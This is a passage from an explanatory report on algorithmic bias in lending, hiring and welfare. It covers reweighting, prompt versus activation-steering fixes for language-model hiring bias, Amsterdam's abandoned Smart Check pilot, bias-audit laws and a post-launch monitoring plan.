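The search on the income data often passed over the model that had the smallest gap on new people, so a company that rejected such a model may have searched in good faith. A claimant's proposed alternative can also look better than it is, because anyone who already knows the outcomes can write a rule that fits them perfectly and has no disparity. Laufer and colleagues conclude that courts will have to judge whether a proposed alternative is reasonable, for instance by considering whether it is much more complicated than the original.

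Retraining cannot correct a wrong label. If developers had looked for a replacement for Impact Pro by retraining it on the same label, every candidate would have predicted cost, and they would have rejected models that were better at predicting illness but worse at predicting cost.

### How lenders search in practice

US lenders have tested their models for discrimination for decades. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about this testing. Most lenders search for a fairer model by removing one input at a time and retraining. This can miss overlapping proxies, like the postal code and branch in the earlier example. A few lenders build thousands of models and choose the fairest of those within 1% or 2% of the best performance.

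Business executives usually decide how much model performance to give up to reduce a disparity, and they can overrule the fair lending team. One participant said modelers would argue that a change of 0.000001 in the AUC was meaningful. Another pointed out that some companies let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it, yet won't accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity. This is a strong objection, because a company that tolerates such a loss before retraining can hardly claim that avoiding it is a business necessity.

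Legal caution also makes the search less effective. Many lenders keep data on race and sex away from modelers for fear of committing disparate treatment. Some also withhold the test results, so modelers learn that they must change a model but not what is wrong with it. One lender lets its modelers use an automatic bias estimator but limits the number of runs, because enough runs would indirectly reveal the demographic data.

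For the same reason, many lenders avoid methods that use group membership in training. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) describes a drawback of this at a large online lender. Loans to Black borrowers were less profitable than loans to other racial groups, and loans to men were less profitable than loans to women, which suggests that the model underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers and to men. Adding race and sex to the model would have corrected the error but violated fair lending law.

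### Instructions and internal edits for language models

An employer that uses a general language model can't change the model's label or retrain it on better records, but it can easily tell it to be fair. Gerszberg and colleagues tested this on older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They told the models to evaluate everyone without bias, asked them to explain their answers, or did both. Neither method reduced sex bias consistently. Asking for explanations also made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire any given candidate, so a prompt meant to correct bias can in effect raise the cut-off for hiring.

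Instructions can appear to work in a simple test and then fail in use. That happened when Karvonen and Marks added details about a real employer to their prompts. They then tried changing the model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it reads. By comparing activations for texts that signal different groups, a researcher can find a direction that tracks race or sex. Calling the activations *h*, the direction *v* (with length 1) and a neutral value *m*, the edit is:

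*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v* + *mv*

This gives every applicant the same value along that direction and leaves the rest of *h* unchanged. The researchers found their directions with a simple artificial dataset, but the edit also worked on realistic applications. It reduced gaps in interview rates from as much as 12% to typically below 1%, and never above 2.5%. The models otherwise performed about as well as before.

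This evidence is much better than the evidence for any prompt, but an employer can use the method only if it has access to the model's internals. Companies that sell closed models, such as GPT or Claude, don't give customers that access. The edit may also miss signals, such as dialect or a gap in employment, that lie along other directions.

Internal changes can have side effects too. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) examines a related technique that adds a direction instead of neutralizing one. Across 67 behaviors in three open models, changing one behavior commonly changed others, though the researchers could largely predict these effects beforehand. After any internal change, an employer should repeat its paired tests for traits it did not try to correct, and check that the model still ranks stronger résumés above weaker ones.

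### How reweighting moves errors between groups

Reweighting makes some training records count for more than others. In the usual method, each record's weight is the number of records of its kind there would be if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by the actual number. Suppose a welfare agency has 1,000 past applications, 200 of them from group A:

| | Actual records | Expected if unrelated | Weight |
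|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, error found | 40 | 24 | 0.60 |
| Group A, no error | 160 | 176 | 1.10 |
| Group B, error found | 80 | 96 | 1.20 |
| Group B, no error | 720 | 704 | 0.98 |

Before weighting, the error rate is 20% in group A and 10% in group B. Afterward, it is 12% in both. Group A's rate changes four times as much because group B is larger, so the overall rate is already close to group B's.

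This is an improvement if the original difference came from biased caseworkers, but if the difference was real, the model will now miss more true cases in group A. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, measured that harm in 3,000 rounds of simulated health data with accurate labels. When the disease rate was 13.5% in a minority group and 10% in the majority, the model missed 36.8% of the minority's cases after reweighting, up from 30.7% before, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 people in the minority group.

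The gap in missed cases shrank, but about three-quarters of the reduction came from worse results for the minority. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so a hospital that checked only accuracy and the gap would have concluded that the correction worked. These models could use group membership as an input, and the effect may differ in models that can't.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built Smart Check to choose which welfare applications its staff should investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people at home, and more than half of their investigations of applications find nothing wrong. The city wanted to investigate fewer applications, find problems in a larger share of those it investigated, and reduce bias below that of its caseworkers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes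 how the city consulted outside experts and shared several versions of the model with journalists.

The model used 15 inputs, including previous benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out sex, nationality and postal code, and dropped age after objections from its Participation Council, which represented benefit recipients. In March 2022, the council still called for an end to the project. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an employee, who checked whether they needed investigating. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, a second employee then investigated and a third made the final decision.

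The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. More than half had the label "investigation-worthy", although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The city admitted that this label depended on subjective judgment.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first model:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
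|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants by every measure except the false discovery rate, which made it look harsher on Dutch ones. The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalize the share of all applicants in each group that the model wrongly flagged. That share was about 30% higher for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch ones. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. Caseworkers had the opposite bias and wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often.

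The table's figures imply that about 60% of non-Dutch and 47% of Dutch applicants were investigation-worthy. They therefore describe a sample with many suspicious cases, not the ordinary applicants the model would have to judge.

The city then reweighted the training records by nationality. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western nationality. It did the reverse for the other cases. In the city's tests, the new model wrongly flagged almost the same share of each group. However, the gap in false discovery rates grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined. Internal tests also suggested the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

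In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. This time women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports found that the model led to more investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. The city, however, reports on its research site, openresearch.amsterdam, that the model appeared to perform better, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement, because the journalists worked from group totals that the city supplied, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

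Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city could not rule out discrimination, and the city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

### Why the bias reversed

The number of investigations probably rose because the cut-off was much too low. In training data where half the cases were investigation-worthy, a score of 0.56 meant roughly a 56% chance that a case was investigation-worthy. If only 7% of ordinary applicants were investigation-worthy and nothing else had changed, the same score would mean a chance of about 9%. Lighthouse Reports notes that the city could easily have raised the cut-off. But a low cut-off doesn't explain why the model became biased against different groups.

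Reweighting may have overcorrected for nationality. The weights lowered non-Western applicants' scores to offset a difference between nationalities in the records of past investigations. If that difference was smaller among ordinary applicants, the weights would have lowered the scores too much. This can't easily explain the result for women, though, because the city did not reweight by sex.

A change in the applicants could explain both reversals. The training records covered people whom caseworkers had already found suspicious, while the pilot covered everyone who applied. The pilot's bias was also in the same direction as the caseworkers'. Perhaps women and Dutch applicants more often had unusual but correct paperwork, or perhaps investigators judged their cases differently. The city could have distinguished between these explanations by having several investigators judge the same applications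 without seeing the applicant's sex or nationality.

Chance could also plausibly explain the difference. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 9% of the men and 11% of the women, making the women's rate 22% higher. A gap at least that large would appear about 18% of the time even if the model treated both sexes alike.

The evidence best supports a badly set cut-off combined with a change in who was being scored, but it doesn't establish why the bias reversed. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted perhaps another 12 months of testing. This was not reasonable, because the model had not clearly found more errors than caseworkers did, and further mistakes would have harmed welfare applicants.

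Stopping Smart Check also had a downside, because the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions, by its own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias but has postponed it several times. Hans de Zwart, an adviser who opposed Smart Check, suggested using the technology instead to look for people who are entitled to benefits but don't apply.

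### What the law requires organizations to test

New York City has required a bias audit for automated hiring tools since July 2023. An independent auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and race or gives them high scores, and the employer publishes a summary. The law sets no pass mark and doesn't require audits to test for age or disability bias, so a required audit wouldn't have to cover the age bias alleged against Workday.

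Few employers seem to publish these audits. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. The others may have been following the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools are covered, and outsiders can't tell which employers use such a tool.

The EU's AI Act classes most AI for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits as high-risk. Developers of these systems must check their data for bias and provide for human oversight. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. Colorado's 2024 law, as passed, required organizations to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to carry out impact assessments. The state later postponed its start to June 30, 2026. Because the requirements and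 dates may change, an organization should check the current versions before relying on either law.

Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its main credit regulation, effective July 21, 2026. Lenders still have reason to test for it, because disparate impact liability remains under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, as Mondaq points out. Black and colleagues add that courts have consistently read the underlying credit statute as covering disparate impact too.

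The rule may still reduce testing. Lenders told Black and colleagues that they tested mainly because government examiners regularly inspected their work, and that they worried less about lawsuits. One said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review". If these lenders are typical, a requirement to publish an audit will achieve less than regular inspections by someone who can demand changes.

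### A monitoring plan

Amsterdam's correction passed its tests and failed within months of meeting real applicants, so an organization needs to keep measuring after launch. How many people it must measure depends on the size of the gap it wants to detect. For two groups with rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number needed in each group is about:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

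The constant gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap and a 5% chance of a false alarm.

| Rates to tell apart | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 9% and 11% | about 3,530 |
| 10% and 15% | about 680 |
| 20% and 30% | about 290 |

If Smart Check's rates for men and women were close to those in the first row, the pilot needed about 7,000 applications instead of 1,600. Testing the false positive rate takes even more people, because only those without the outcome count toward it.

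A welfare agency could start with the plan below. The thresholds are examples, and the agency should set its own before launch.

| Measure, by group | When | What triggers a review |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | Monthly | One group's rate is 1.25 times another's, or the total is a quarter above plan |
| Share wrongly flagged | Once the sample is large enough | The 95% confidence interval for the gap excludes zero |
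| Cases missed, from a random sample of unflagged applications | Every six months | One group's miss rate is 5 points higher, beyond what chance explains |
| Overrides, by direction, and successful appeals | Quarterly | Staff excuse one group more often at the same score |
| Paired tests, where the system reads text | Before every change to the model or prompt | A new gap, or an interval too wide to rule one out |

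A single test that finds a gap should start an investigation, not an automatic shutdown. An agency that runs one test a month at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹²). It should check the finding on new cases and pause the system if the gap appears again. If the harm is severe, for example if wrongly flagged families lose their income, it should pause the system immediately.

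The agency should also keep sending a random tenth of applications through the old process. This permanent comparison group would show whether a new gap comes from the model or from a change in who applies. Lighthouse Reports says the model completely replaced caseworkers' screening during Amsterdam's pilot, which left nothing to compare it with, but Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed the same applications.

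A named person outside the department that benefits from the system should have the power to halt it. Fair lending teams lack that power because executives can overrule them. The person with that power needs access to the group data, and the engineers who must fix the model need to see the results. Nobody will be willing to halt the system unless the agency has enough trained caseworkers to take over the same day.
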